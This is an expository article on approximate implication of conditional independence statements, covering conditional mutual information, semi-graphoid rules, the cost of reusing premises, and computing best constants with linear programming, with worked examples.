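# Approximate implication of conditional independence statements: when an exact proof survives small errors

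## What it means for an independence implication to hold approximately

Two random variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when the same is true for someone who already knows the third. Some independence statements follow from others, and since the late 1970s statisticians, database theorists and people who work with graphical models (diagrams of which variables depend on which) have worked out many of the rules. The classical rules assume that the premises hold exactly, which they almost never do in real data. The theory of approximate implication studies whether a conclusion still approximately holds when every premise is slightly wrong.

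If a variable A is independent of B, and independent of C given B, then A is independent of C, because B carries no information about A and C adds none once B is known. If each premise is off by 0.01 bits, A and C share at most 0.02 bits, so they cannot be strongly dependent. For comparison, a guess at a fair coin toss that is right 56% of the time carries about 0.01 bits about the toss, while a perfect report carries one bit. Other implications are just as valid when their premises are exact, but they don't guarantee that small errors in the premises leave only a small error in the conclusion.

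### Measuring dependence in bits

The entropy of a random variable X with finitely many values is H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x), the average uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has entropy 1 and a constant has entropy 0. Several variables can be treated as one, so H(XY) is the entropy of the pair. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) = H(XY) − H(X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y, which database theorists call a functional dependency. For example, a date determines the weekday, so H(weekday | date) = 0.

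Conditional mutual information combines four entropies:

```
I(A;B|C) = H(AC) + H(BC) − H(ABC) − H(C)
```

The conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) is the number of bits of information that A and B still carry about each other once C is known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. Without C, it is the ordinary mutual information I(A;B). If X and Y are independent fair coin tosses and Z records whether they differ, then I(X;Y) = 0, but I(X;Y|Z) = 2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 1, because anyone who knows Z can work out Y from X. Conditioning can therefore create dependence. Functional dependencies fit the same formula, because I(B;B|A) = H(B|A).

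Nearly everything that follows rests on the chain rule, which one can check by writing out the entropies:

```
I(A;BC|D) = I(A;B|D) + I(A;C|BD)
```

With the two coins, I(Z;XY) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X) = 0 + 1: the first coin alone is useless for predicting Z, and the second then settles it. The chain rule also disposes of the opening case, which Kenig (2025), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, uses as a first example:

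```
I(A;C) ≤ I(A;BC) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) ≤ 0.01 + 0.01
```

The first step holds because I(A;BC) also equals I(A;C) + I(A;B|C), and the last term is never negative. The bound is also the best possible. Let A be a pair of independent fair coin tosses, let B be a guess at the first toss that is right 56% of the time, and let C consist of B together with an independent, equally accurate guess at the second. Each premise is then off by about 0.01 bits, and I(A;C) is about 0.02 bits, the most the bound allows.

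### The rules of inference

X ⟂ Y | Z means that X is independent of Y given Z. Four rules, called the semi-graphoid rules, hold in every distribution. In the examples, X is the roll of a die, Y is a passer-by's height, W is that person's weight, and Z can be anything already known, or nothing.

- Symmetry: X ⟂ Y | Z gives Y ⟂ X | Z. If height does not help to predict the die, the die does not help to predict height. In bits, I(X;Y|Z) = I(Y;X|Z).
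- Decomposition: X ⟂ YW | Z gives X ⟂ Y | Z. A die independent of height and weight together is independent of height. In bits, I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;YW|Z).
- Weak union: X ⟂ YW | Z gives X ⟂ Y | WZ. The same die is still independent of height for someone who has learnt the weight. In bits, I(X;Y|WZ) ≤ I(X;YW|Z).
- Contraction: X ⟂ Y | Z and X ⟂ W | YZ give X ⟂ YW | Z. If the die is independent of height, and of weight given height, it is independent of the pair. In bits, I(X;YW|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|YZ).

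Contraction is the chain rule, and decomposition and weak union are each the chain rule with one non-negative term dropped. The opening case uses contraction once, then decomposition once.

People who reason about graphical models often use a fifth rule, the intersection rule: X ⟂ Y | ZW and X ⟂ W | ZY give X ⟂ YW | Z. Under this rule, if height doesn't help predict the die once the weight is known, and weight doesn't help once the height is known, then the two together don't help. The rule can fail. Let X, Y and W be three copies of a single coin toss. Once either Y or W is known, the other adds nothing about X, so both premises hold exactly, but Y and W together determine X. The rule is valid when every combination of values has positive probability, but Kenig proved that even then no inequality bounds the error in the conclusion by a finite constant times the errors in the premises.

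### Exact and approximate implication

The definitions in use come from Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*. Let σ₁, …, σₖ be the premises and τ the conclusion, each of them a conditional independence statement or a functional dependency, and write I(σ) for the conditional mutual information that belongs to σ. There is an exact implication when I(τ) = 0 in every distribution where all the I(σᵢ) are zero. There is an approximate implication with factor λ when

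```
I(τ) ≤ λ · ( I(σ₁) + … + I(σₖ) )     for every distribution
```

An exact implication relaxes if a single finite λ works for every distribution, however many values the variables take and however small some probabilities are. Each premise may also have its own coefficient, as in 3·I(σ₁) + 2·I(σ₂). This doesn't change whether the implication relaxes, because the largest coefficient can serve as λ for all the premises.

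An approximate implication always yields the exact one. If the premises are all zero, the inequality becomes 0 ≤ I(τ) ≤ λ · 0, so I(τ) = 0. Kenig and Suciu call the converse question, whether a valid exact implication also holds approximately with some finite λ, the relaxation problem. They became interested in it through databases, where constraints used to be rules that an administrator set and the system enforced. Now programs often mine constraints from the data, for instance by learning dependencies from a clean reference table to find errors in another, and a mined constraint may hold only to a certain degree. Kenig makes the same point about graphical models, since most methods for learning a graph begin with independences estimated from samples. If an implication relaxes, all the existing methods for exact proofs still apply, and one only has to keep track of the constant λ.

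Other measures of dependence exist, and mutual information is preferred mainly for convenience. It is zero exactly when the independence holds, and the chain rule lets errors along a proof add without conversion between steps. It can also express many of the constraints that database theorists study. If a row of a table is picked uniformly at random, the columns become random variables, and a functional dependency holds in the table exactly when the matching conditional entropy is zero. Kenig and Suciu take from Lee's 1987 work a similar match for multivalued dependencies, which require that, for each value of some columns X, every Y-value and every Z-value that occur with it also occur together with it in some row. The match holds for saturated statements, in which X, Y and Z together contain every column, but it can fail when a column is left over. For example, suppose the first two columns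 of a five-row table contain the pairs (a,c), (b,c), (a,d), (b,d) and (b,d), and a third column distinguishes the last two rows. All four combinations occur, but a has probability 2/5 overall and 1/2 among the rows with c, so the first two columns are not independent.

I(A;B) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true joint distribution of A and B to the one they would have if they were independent. The divergence D(P‖Q) is the average of log₂(P/Q) under P. Pinsker's inequality states that the probabilities P and Q assign to any event differ by at most √(0.35·D), with D in bits. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) uses this inequality to turn a bound on the divergence into a bound on the difference in probability. In the opening case, where the mutual information is 0.02 bits, an event can be up to about 8 percentage points more or less likely than it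 would be under independence. Because the bound grows as the square root of the divergence, halving it requires reducing the mutual information to a quarter. Conditional mutual information is also an average over the values of the conditioning variable. If A and B share a whole bit, but only when C takes a value of probability 0.01, then I(A;B|C) is 0.01 bits.

### Graphs as statements about a distribution

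Many proofs about independence use graphs in place of lists of statements. A directed acyclic graph has a node for each variable and arrows that never lead from a node back to itself; the parents of a node are the nodes with arrows into it. To build a Bayes net, one usually starts from the graph, gives each variable a distribution conditional on its parents, and multiplies these to get a joint distribution. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* instead starts from a joint distribution P and treats a graph as a claim, which may be true or false, that P equals the product of its own conditionals P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

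In this reading, only the missing arrows constrain the distribution. An arrow permits a dependence without requiring one, so a distribution in which all variables are independent satisfies every graph, as Wentworth points out in *Natural Latents*. In Wentworth's approximate version, P satisfies a graph to within ε when the Bayes-net error, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to the product, is at most ε.

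It turns out to be a sum of conditional mutual informations. Number the variables so that parents always come before their children. Any distribution at all is the product of the terms P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), whereas the graph's product conditions each variable on its parents only. Divide the first product by the second, take logarithms and average:

```
error = Σᵢ  average of log₂ [ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) / P(xᵢ | parents) ]
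      = Σᵢ  [ H(Xᵢ | parents) − H(Xᵢ | X₁ … Xᵢ₋₁) ]
      = Σᵢ  I( Xᵢ ; earlier non-parents | parents )
```

The last line follows because the difference between the two entropies is how much the uncertainty about Xᵢ drops when someone who knows the parents also learns the other earlier variables.

*Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues, 2013) states the identity for the smallest divergence from P to any distribution that fits the graph. This quantity equals the Bayes-net error. If Q is any distribution that fits the graph, D(P‖Q) equals the Bayes-net error plus, for each node, an average divergence between P's conditional for that node given its parents and Q's. These extra terms are non-negative and vanish when Q has the same conditionals as P, so the Bayes-net error is the divergence from P to the nearest distribution that fits the graph. *Conditions Under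 Which Conditional Independence and Scoring Methods Lead to Identical Selection* (2013) also describes the closest distribution node by node.

The identity means that assuming a graph with error ε is the same as assuming a list of independences, one per node, whose errors sum to ε. Kenig calls this list the recursive basis of the graph. The individual terms depend on the order of the variables, but their sum does not, and sometimes this alone is enough for a proof. For example, suppose a graph on A, B and C has a single arrow, from B to C, and no edges at A. In the order B, C, A, the only non-zero term is I(A;BC). In the order A, B, C, the terms are I(A;B) and I(A;C|B). Therefore I(A;BC) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B), which is the chain rule step in the opening case.

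For three dice, a graph without arrows means that all three are jointly independent. The error of this claim is I(X₂;X₁) + I(X₃;X₁X₂), with no term for the first die in the order. If each die shares at most ε bits of information with the other two together, both terms are at most ε, so the dice are jointly independent to within 2ε.

### Three classes of vectors

To test an implication, one needs to know which combinations of entropies can occur, and there are three nested classes to test it over. A distribution of n variables has 2ⁿ − 1 entropies, one for each non-empty subset, which together form its entropy vector. The narrowest class, the set of all entropy vectors, is awkward to work with because from three variables on it is not even closed under scaling. Suciu (2024), in *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems*, retells Zhang and Yeung's argument about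 the two coins X and Y and the variable Z that records whether they differ: multiplying their entropy vector by a number c gives another entropy vector only if c is the logarithm of a whole number. Adding the limits of entropy vectors gives the second class, the almost-entropic vectors, which form a closed convex cone, so sums, positive multiples and limits all stay inside. The widest class, the polymatroids, contains every vector that obeys Shannon's basic inequalities (adding a variable never lowers the entropy, and no I(A;B|C) is negative), whether or not any distribution produces it. The polymatroids and the almost-entropic vectors coincide for three variables, but with four or more there are extra polymatroids. If an inequality such as the one that defines approximate implication holds for all entropy vectors, it also holds for their limits, by continuity. Continuity does not guarantee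 this for exact implications, and Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, found conditional statements about entropies that are true of every distribution but false of some limit.

### How good a bound one can hope for

A linear bound with a universal constant is the best outcome, and the opening case has one with λ = 1. Every exact implication that holds for all polymatroids has such a bound, a fact that was already known when Kenig and Suciu gave their proof. The condition is not necessary, because some implications that fail for some polymatroids also have linear bounds. These bounds come from an inequality that Zhang and Yeung discovered in 1998, which holds for all distributions but does not follow from Shannon's inequalities.

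Some implications have only a weaker bound, such as a square root. Kenig and Suciu illustrate the geometry with numbers that are not entropies. Suppose x₁ and x₃ are non-negative and x₁x₃ ≥ x₂². Then x₁ = 0 implies x₂ = 0, but in general x₂ is bounded only by √(x₁x₃). With x₃ = 1, an x₁ of 0.0001 allows x₂ to be 0.01, which is 100 times larger, and an x₁ of 0.000001 allows x₂ to be 0.001, which is 1,000 times larger. No fixed λ therefore guarantees x₂ ≤ λx₁. Similarly, a few conditional independence implications among four variables hold for all almost-entropic vectors but have no linear bound.

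For entropies, a bound that shrinks more slowly than a linear one has to involve the size of the system, as x₃ does in the example. Treating k independent copies of a distribution as one multiplies every entropy and mutual information by k. If the conclusion were always at most the square root of the premises' sum, a distribution with premises summing to s and conclusion t would have to satisfy kt ≤ √(ks) for every k, which is impossible for large k unless t is zero. The same argument turns any increasing bound that depends only on the premises into a linear one, at least for small errors. A square-root bound therefore also needs a cap on the total entropy, or something that plays the same role.

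In the worst case, the premises give no bound on the conclusion, linear or otherwise. This happens when an implication holds for every distribution but fails for some almost-entropic vector. Because that vector is a limit of entropy vectors, there are distributions whose premises are arbitrarily close to zero while the conclusion stays near a fixed positive number, even if the total entropy is capped. *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities (2012)* calls conditional inequalities that fail at a limit "very fragile" and warns that they might mislead in practical applications. The intersection rule has no bound for much the same reason, even when all probabilities are positive, because positive distributions can come arbitrarily close to the three copies of one coin.

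## Turning each step of a proof into an inequality

Each of the four semi-graphoid rules is the exact form of an inequality that holds in every distribution, so unlike the intersection rule, these rules still hold approximately when their premises have small errors. If an exact proof uses only these rules, replacing each step with the matching inequality gives a bound on the conclusion.

Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, proposed the rules as simple properties that underlie much of statistical inference. He had fewer of them: Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, note that he treated decomposition, weak union and contraction as a single rule. Pearl and Paz later gave the name "graphoid" to systems that obey the intersection rule as well, which is where "semi-graphoid" comes from. In bits, Dawid's merger makes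 good sense. All three rules come from the chain rule, which splits the same joint term in two orders:

```
I(X;YW|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|YZ)
          = I(X;W|Z) + I(X;Y|WZ)
```

In contraction, the error in the conclusion is exactly the sum of the errors in the two premises. Decomposition drops a term from the first line and weak union drops one from the second, so neither can raise the error and both often lower it. For example, if X ⟂ YW | Z has an error of 0.05 bits, of which 0.04 is information X and W share given Z, then weak union gives X ⟂ Y | WZ with an error of 0.01 bits.

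This argument uses only the chain rule and the fact that no term is negative. *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* (2010) derives the rules in this way for any measure of dependence with these two properties, so the same argument works for all such measures.

Kenig proves a combined version of decomposition and weak union. Starting from X ⟂ Y | Z, deleting any number of variables from either side, or moving them from either side into the condition, never increases the error. For instance, deleting C and moving B into the condition turns AB ⟂ CD into A ⟂ D | B. But deleting a variable from the condition can create dependence. If X, Y and Z are copies of one coin toss, X ⟂ Y | Z holds exactly, but X and Y share a bit. Adding a variable that the statement doesn't mention can also create dependence, as with the two independent coins that share a bit once someone learns whether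 they differ.

### A proof with its errors

Ann and Bob work in one office, and Carol and Dan work in another. Let A, B, C and D be the minutes at which they arrive one morning. Suppose that Ann's time is nearly independent of Bob's, that Carol's is nearly independent of Dan's, and that the two offices are nearly independent of each other:

```
p = I(A;B)   = 0.01
q = I(C;D)   = 0.02
r = I(AB;CD) = 0.03
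```

If all three were zero, the women's times together would be independent of the men's times together (AC ⟂ BD). We want to know how far from independent they can be given the errors above.

The proof is shorter with one derived rule, which Pearl and colleagues call mixing: X ⟂ Y and XY ⟂ W give X ⟂ YW. (Together with symmetry and decomposition, it is enough to derive every valid consequence of independences that all have the same condition.) Mixing is weak union, which turns XY ⟂ W into X ⟂ W | Y, followed by contraction. Its inequality is therefore

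```
I(X;YW) = I(X;Y) + I(X;W|Y) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(XY;W)
```

The proof takes four steps after the premises. The last two columns give a bound on each line's error, first in symbols and then in bits.

```
1.  A ⟂ B      premise                p              0.01
2.  C ⟂ D      premise                q              0.02
3.  AB ⟂ CD    premise                r              0.03
4.  AB ⟂ D     decomposition of 3     r              0.03
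5.  A ⟂ BD     mixing of 1 and 4      p + r          0.04
6.  C ⟂ ABD    mixing of 2 and 3      q + r          0.05
7.  AC ⟂ BD    mixing of 5 and 6      p + q + 2r     0.09
```

Line 4 drops Carol from the premise about the offices, which leaves the bound unchanged. Line 5 adds the 0.01 bits that Ann shares with Bob to the 0.03 bits that the pair may share with Dan. Line 6 does the same for Carol. Line 7 applies mixing with BD as X, A as Y and C as W. This adds the bounds from lines 5 and 6, so the two groups share at most 0.09 bits.

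### The cost of using a premise twice

The errors in the premises add up to only 0.06 bits. The other 0.03 arises because the proof uses the premise about the offices twice, once in deriving line 5 and again in deriving line 6, and each use adds r to the total. Likewise, if two later steps both use line 6, all the errors accumulated in line 6 count twice.

Here the second charge is avoidable. Neither use needs the whole premise. Line 5 needs only I(A;D|B), what Ann's time tells about Dan's once Bob's is known. Line 6 needs only I(AB;C|D), what the first office tells about Carol's time once Dan's is known. The chain rule, applied to the joint term before anything else, shows that these are separate parts of r:

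```
I(AB;CD) = I(AB;D) + I(AB;C|D)
         = I(B;D) + I(A;D|B) + I(AB;C|D)
```

Now the same proof runs again, with each part entering once:

```
I(A;BD)  = p + I(A;D|B)
I(C;ABD) = q + I(AB;C|D)
I(AC;BD) ≤ I(A;BD) + I(C;ABD)
         = p + q + I(A;D|B) + I(AB;C|D)
         ≤ p + q + r = 0.06
```

The bound falls from 0.09 to 0.06 bits, and the factor in the approximate implication falls from 2 to 1. Neither can be lowered further, as an example shows. Suppose Ann's time shares 0.01 bits with Bob's through one cause, and 0.03 bits with Dan's through a second, unrelated cause, while Carol's shares 0.02 bits with Dan's through a third. All three premises then have the errors assumed above, and the women's times share exactly 0.06 bits with the men's.

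Kenig and Suciu use this technique to get a factor of 1 for some classes of premises. They split a premise in two with the chain rule, use one part immediately, and keep the other as a premise for the rest of the proof. A later proof by Kenig combines this technique with deliberate reuse of premises. To bound a conclusion with k variables on one side, it splits the conclusion into k statements with one variable on that side, and bounds each statement by the full sum of the premises. Each of these smaller proofs has a factor of 1, but together they count every premise k times, so the overall factor is k.

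Some reuse is unavoidable. If we replace the premise C ⟂ D in the office example with C ⟂ D | AB, so that Carol's and Dan's times are independent for someone who knows the other two, the conclusion still follows. Decomposition gives AB ⟂ C, contraction with the new premise gives C ⟂ ABD, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The office premise again counts twice, but its two uses now involve I(A;D|B) and I(AB;C), which can overlap.

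For example, let A and B be independent fair coin tosses, and let C and D both record whether the tosses differ. The premises A ⟂ B and C ⟂ D | AB hold exactly, and the office premise has an error of one bit, the entropy of the shared record. But A and C together determine both tosses, as do B and D, so I(AC;BD) = 2 bits. The conclusion's error is twice the sum of the premises' errors, so no bound with a factor below 2 can hold for every distribution.

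Larger coefficients can be necessary too. Suppose that X and Y each nearly determine a variable Z. If X and Y are nearly independent given U, then U must nearly determine Z as well, because Z is something that X and Y have in common:

```
H(Z|U) ≤ I(X;Y|U) + H(Z|X) + H(Z|Y)
```

To prove this, write H(Z|U) as H(Z|XU) + I(X;Z|U). The first term is at most H(Z|X). The second is at most I(X;YZ|U), which the chain rule splits into I(X;Y|U) and I(X;Z|YU), and the last of these is at most H(Z|Y). The inequality holds for any choice of variables, so one can apply it repeatedly:

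```
H(Z|U) ≤ I(X;Y|U) + H(Z|X) + H(Z|Y)
H(Z|V) ≤ I(X;Y|V) + H(Z|X) + H(Z|Y)
H(Z|W) ≤ I(U;V|W) + H(Z|U) + H(Z|V)
H(Z)   ≤ I(X;W)   + H(Z|X) + H(Z|W)
```

Substituting each line into the ones below it gives

```
H(Z) ≤ I(X;Y|U) + I(X;Y|V) + I(U;V|W) + I(X;W) + 3·H(Z|X) + 2·H(Z|Y)
```

If all the terms on the right are zero, Z is a constant. Each coefficient is the number of times the proof uses a premise, which is 3 for the premise that X determines Z and 2 for the premise that Y determines Z. Kenig and Suciu, who take the inequality from earlier work, checked by computer that lowering either the 3 or the 2 makes it fail for some polymatroid. The next section covers how to find the smallest possible coefficients by computer.

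### The sum of the errors and the largest error

Bounds are commonly stated in two ways. One multiplies the sum of the premises' errors by a constant, which is how λ is defined. The other multiplies the largest error by a constant, which is natural when a program has accepted every independence whose estimated error is below a threshold and nobody has kept the individual estimates.

Both constants come from the coefficients, which are 1, 1 and 2 in the first version of the office proof. The factor on the sum is the largest coefficient, 2, and the factor on the largest error is their total, 4. The premises' errors sum to 0.06 bits and the largest is 0.03, so both simplified bounds are 0.12 bits, while the separate coefficients give 0.09. After the rework, all three coefficients are 1, so the bound by the sum is 0.06 and the bound by the largest error is 3 × 0.03 = 0.09. The coefficients are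 worth keeping separate until the end of a proof.

The difference matters most when there are many premises. Kenig gives a family of implications whose premises are that X₁ is independent of X₂, of X₃ given X₂, of X₄ given X₂ and X₃, and so on. The conclusion is that X₁ is independent of all the others together. By the chain rule, the conclusion's error is exactly the sum of the premises' errors. The factor on the sum is therefore 1 for any number of variables, while the factor on the largest error is the number of premises.

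Even when the factor on the sum is 1, the conclusion can be much less accurate than a typical premise, because the errors add up. If someone tosses a fair coin, writes down the result, and puts the note in one of 100 envelopes at random, the other envelopes hold only blank paper. When the envelopes are opened one by one, each adds on average 0.01 bits about the toss to what the earlier ones revealed, because it has a 1 in 100 chance of holding the note. Each premise, that the next envelope adds nothing, is therefore nearly true. But the conclusion, that all the envelopes together are independent of the toss, is as false as it can be, because together they reveal the result, which is one full bit.

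In a long proof, tracking only the largest error can also make the bound far too loose. The error after a contraction is at most twice the larger of the two errors that went into it, but using only that figure doubles the bound at every contraction. Deriving the conclusion about the 100 envelopes takes 99 contractions, so this method gives a bound of 2⁹⁹ × 0.01 bits, whereas adding the errors gives 1 bit. Length alone does not loosen the bound, because decomposition and weak union never increase the error, and a contraction that brings in a new premise adds only that premise's error.

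### Every semi-graphoid proof gives a finite factor

The procedure works for any proof that uses only the four rules. Beside each line, write one coefficient for every premise. A premise has coefficient 1 for itself and 0 for the others. Symmetry, decomposition and weak union copy the coefficients of the line they start from, and contraction adds the coefficients of its two lines. If the last line has coefficients c₁, …, cₖ, then

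```
I(τ) ≤ c₁·I(σ₁) + … + cₖ·I(σₖ)
```

holds for every distribution, and the largest cᵢ serves as λ. Each cᵢ is the number of times the premise σᵢ appears when one writes the proof out in full, repeating the derivation of a line each time a later step uses it.

These numbers are finite because a proof has finitely many lines, and they depend only on the proof, not on the distribution. A contraction at most doubles the largest coefficient so far, so a proof with m contractions has λ ≤ 2ᵐ. This bound is usually much too large. For example, the office proof contains three contractions, one in each use of mixing, so the bound is 8, but its actual factor is 2 before the rework and 1 after it.

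The converse fails, because an implication can have a good bound without having a semi-graphoid proof. Pearl and Paz conjectured that the four rules yield every valid consequence of a list of independences, but Studený refuted this, as Pearl and colleagues report. Take the four statements A ⟂ B, A ⟂ B | CD, C ⟂ D | A and C ⟂ D | B, for any variables A, B, C and D. Apart from symmetry, none of the rules gets anything new out of them. Decomposition and weak union need a statement with several variables on one side, and no two of the four fit together for contraction. Yet writing out the entropies shows that

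```
I(A;B) + I(A;B|CD) + I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B)
   = I(C;D) + I(C;D|AB) + I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D)
```

Every term on the right is non-negative, so each is at most the sum on the left. The four statements therefore imply C ⟂ D and the other three independences on the right, each with a factor of 1.

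## Computing the best constant with linear programming

An identity like the one behind Studený's implication is quick to check, but finding one by hand is mostly guesswork. Linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints, finds such identities automatically. It also gives the smallest factor provable from Shannon's inequalities, and it doesn't need an exact proof to start from.

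In a small example, Ann knows X, Bob knows Y, and X and Y are independent. Someone sends both of them the same message Z. If Z is constant (H(Z) = 0), they learn nothing from it, and what they know stays independent (XZ ⟂ YZ). We want to know how much information they can have in common when X and Y are only nearly independent and Z carries a little information.

### Why there is always a finite factor

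All of Shannon's inequalities for n variables follow from a finite list, the elemental inequalities. Each has the form H(A | all the other variables) ≥ 0 or I(A;B|K) ≥ 0, where A and B are single variables and K is any set of the others, possibly empty. The list has n + 2ⁿ⁻²·n(n−1)/2 entries, or 9 for three variables and 28 for four.

The polymatroids are the vectors that satisfy the whole list, so they form a cone with finitely many flat faces. Such a cone also has finitely many edges, which run from the origin to infinity, and every polymatroid is a sum of points on these edges. *Entropy Functions on Two-Dimensional Faces of Polymatroidal Region of Degree Four* (2025) gives 8 edges for three variables and 41 for four. This is enough to show that an exact implication relaxes if it holds for all polymatroids:

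1. Pick one non-zero point on each edge. If the premises are all zero there, the conclusion is zero too, because the exact implication holds for that point.
2. If the premises are not all zero, divide the conclusion by the sum of the premises. The result is a finite number.
3. Let λ be the largest of these ratios. It is finite because there are finitely many edges, and on every edge the conclusion is at most λ times the premises' sum.
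4. Any other polymatroid is a sum of points on the edges. Conditional mutual information is a weighted sum of entropies, so both sides of the inequality add up, and it holds for this polymatroid as well.

For three variables, we can do this by hand. Seven of the eight edges come from a single fair coin toss, with some variables equal to the toss and the others constant. The eighth comes from two independent fair tosses, X and Y, with Z indicating whether they differ.

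```
edge                          I(X;Y)   H(Z)   I(XZ;YZ)   ratio
X copies the toss               0       0        0         –
Y copies it                     0       0        0         –
Z copies it                     0       1        1         1
X and Y copy it                 1       0        1         1
X and Z copy it                 0       1        1         1
Y and Z copy it                 0       1        1         1
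all three copy it               1       1        1        1/2
two tosses, Z compares them     0       1        2         2
```

The largest ratio is 2, so I(XZ;YZ) ≤ 2·(I(X;Y) + H(Z)). A factor of 1 is too small because of the last edge, where Ann and Bob each know one toss and a one-bit message tells each of them the other's toss, so they then share two bits. A factor of 2 is enough for every implication among three variables, because every conditional mutual information is 0 or 1 on the first seven edges and 0, 1 or 2 on the last.

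Step 3 fails for a cone with infinitely many edges, because every ratio can be finite without any constant bounding them all. The almost-entropic vectors form such a cone when there are four or more variables, which is why some exact implications have no linear bound.

Listing the edges soon becomes impractical. For six variables, a partial list already has about 40 billion, as Csirmaz (2026), in *On the Supremum of Singleton Ratios in Submodular Functions*, reports. Kenig and Suciu prove the result by duality, which avoids the list. The key fact is Farkas's lemma: if the inequality b ≥ 0 follows from finitely many inequalities g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₘ ≥ 0, all of them linear and without constant terms, then b is a sum of non-negative multiples of the g's. In an exact implication, −I(τ) ≥ 0 follows from the elemental inequalities Eⱼ ≥ 0 together with −I(σᵢ) ≥ 0 for each premise. The lemma therefore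 provides non-negative numbers λᵢ and yⱼ with

```
λ₁·I(σ₁) + … + λₖ·I(σₖ) − I(τ) = y₁·E₁ + … + yₘ·Eₘ
```

The right-hand side is never negative, so I(τ) is at most the weighted sum of the premises.

### The program and its dual

To find the best factor, we treat the entropies as unknowns and look for the worst case. The example has seven unknowns, one for each non-empty set of variables. The first constraint limits the total error of the premises to one bit, and the others are the nine elemental inequalities.

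```
maximise     H(XZ) + H(YZ) − H(XYZ)                 = I(XZ;YZ)

subject to   H(X) + H(Y) − H(XY) + H(Z)    ≤ 1      I(X;Y) + H(Z) ≤ 1

             H(XYZ) − H(YZ)                ≥ 0      H(X|YZ)
             H(XYZ) − H(XZ)                ≥ 0      H(Y|XZ)
             H(XYZ) − H(XY)                ≥ 0      H(Z|XY)
             H(X) + H(Y) − H(XY)           ≥ 0      I(X;Y)
             H(X) + H(Z) − H(XZ)           ≥ 0      I(X;Z)
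             H(Y) + H(Z) − H(YZ)           ≥ 0      I(Y;Z)
             H(XZ) + H(YZ) − H(XYZ) − H(Z) ≥ 0      I(X;Y|Z)
             H(XY) + H(YZ) − H(XYZ) − H(Y) ≥ 0      I(X;Z|Y)
             H(XY) + H(XZ) − H(XYZ) − H(X) ≥ 0      I(Y;Z|X)
```

The maximum is 2. The solver reaches it with an entropy of 1 for each single variable and 2 for each larger set. These are the entropies of the two tosses and their comparison.

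Every linear program has a dual program with the same optimal value. Here the dual looks for the smallest λ that has a proof. Its unknowns are λ and one multiplier for each elemental inequality, none of them negative, and its constraints require both sides of the identity from Farkas's lemma to have the same coefficient for each of the seven entropies. The solution has λ = 2 and four multipliers equal to 1:

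```
2·(I(X;Y) + H(Z)) − I(XZ;YZ) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z) + H(Z|XY)
```

This line is a complete proof that anyone can check by writing out the entropies, without trusting the solver. Subtracting I(X;Y) from both sides sharpens the bound to I(XZ;YZ) ≤ I(X;Y) + 2·H(Z).

When the individual errors are known, each premise can have its own constraint. With I(X;Y) ≤ 0.01 and H(Z) ≤ 0.1, the maximum is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21 bits. Setting both limits to 1 gives a maximum of 3, which is the factor on the largest error.

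An ordinary proof about exact independences also contains an approximate bound if it comes from a linear program. Gattegno and Permuter (2017), in *Extracting analytic proofs from numerically solved Shannon-type Inequalities*, show how to turn a solver's multipliers into a readable proof. In their example, the variables A, B, C and D form a Markov chain, meaning that each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The two ends of the chain then share no more information than the middle pair, and the multipliers give the reason:

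```
I(B;C) + I(A;C|B) + I(AB;D|C) = I(A;D) + I(A;C|D) + I(B;D|AC) + I(B;C|A)
```

The terms I(A;C|B) and I(AB;D|C) are zero in an exact chain and are the errors of the premises in an approximate one. Because no term on the right is negative, I(A;D) is at most I(B;C) plus these two errors.

### How large the factor can be

Kenig and Suciu first conjectured that a factor of 1 is always enough. Their counterexample was the inequality with coefficients 3 and 2 from the previous section. Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger gave an earlier version in *Linear rank inequalities on five or more variables* (2009), while studying the dimensions of five subspaces of a vector space. They added Z as a sixth variable and used a coefficient of 5 for both H(Z|X) and H(Z|Y). Kenig and Suciu lowered these coefficients to 3 and 2.

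Kenig and Suciu also proved that a factor of (2ⁿ)! is enough for any implication among n variables that follows from Shannon's inequalities. The multipliers solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients are all 0, 1 or −1. By Cramer's rule, each multiplier is a quotient of two determinants. The denominator is a non-zero whole number, and the numerator is at most (2ⁿ)!. For six variables, the smallest factor that works for every such implication was then known only to lie between 3 and about 10⁸⁹.

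The range has since narrowed at both ends. Csirmaz gives a tighter bound on determinants of the same kind. Each elemental inequality involves at most four entropies, so each row of the determinant has length at most 2. By Hadamard's inequality, a determinant is at most the product of its row lengths, which here is at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ−1. Csirmaz doesn't discuss approximate implication, but the bound applies there too. Each edge of the cone has a point whose entropies are whole numbers no larger than this bound. At that point, the premises sum to zero or to at least 1, and the conclusion is at most the largest entropy, so the ratio has the same bound.

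The lower bound on the factor rises with the number of variables. Take n − 1 independent fair coin tosses and their parity (whether the number of heads is odd). Let the premises be that the tosses are independent, that the parity and the other tosses together determine each toss, and that the parity is constant. If all three hold, the other tosses determine each toss but are also independent of it, so every toss is constant. Here only the last premise fails, by one bit, while the tosses have a joint entropy of n − 1 bits. The factor must therefore be at least n − 1.

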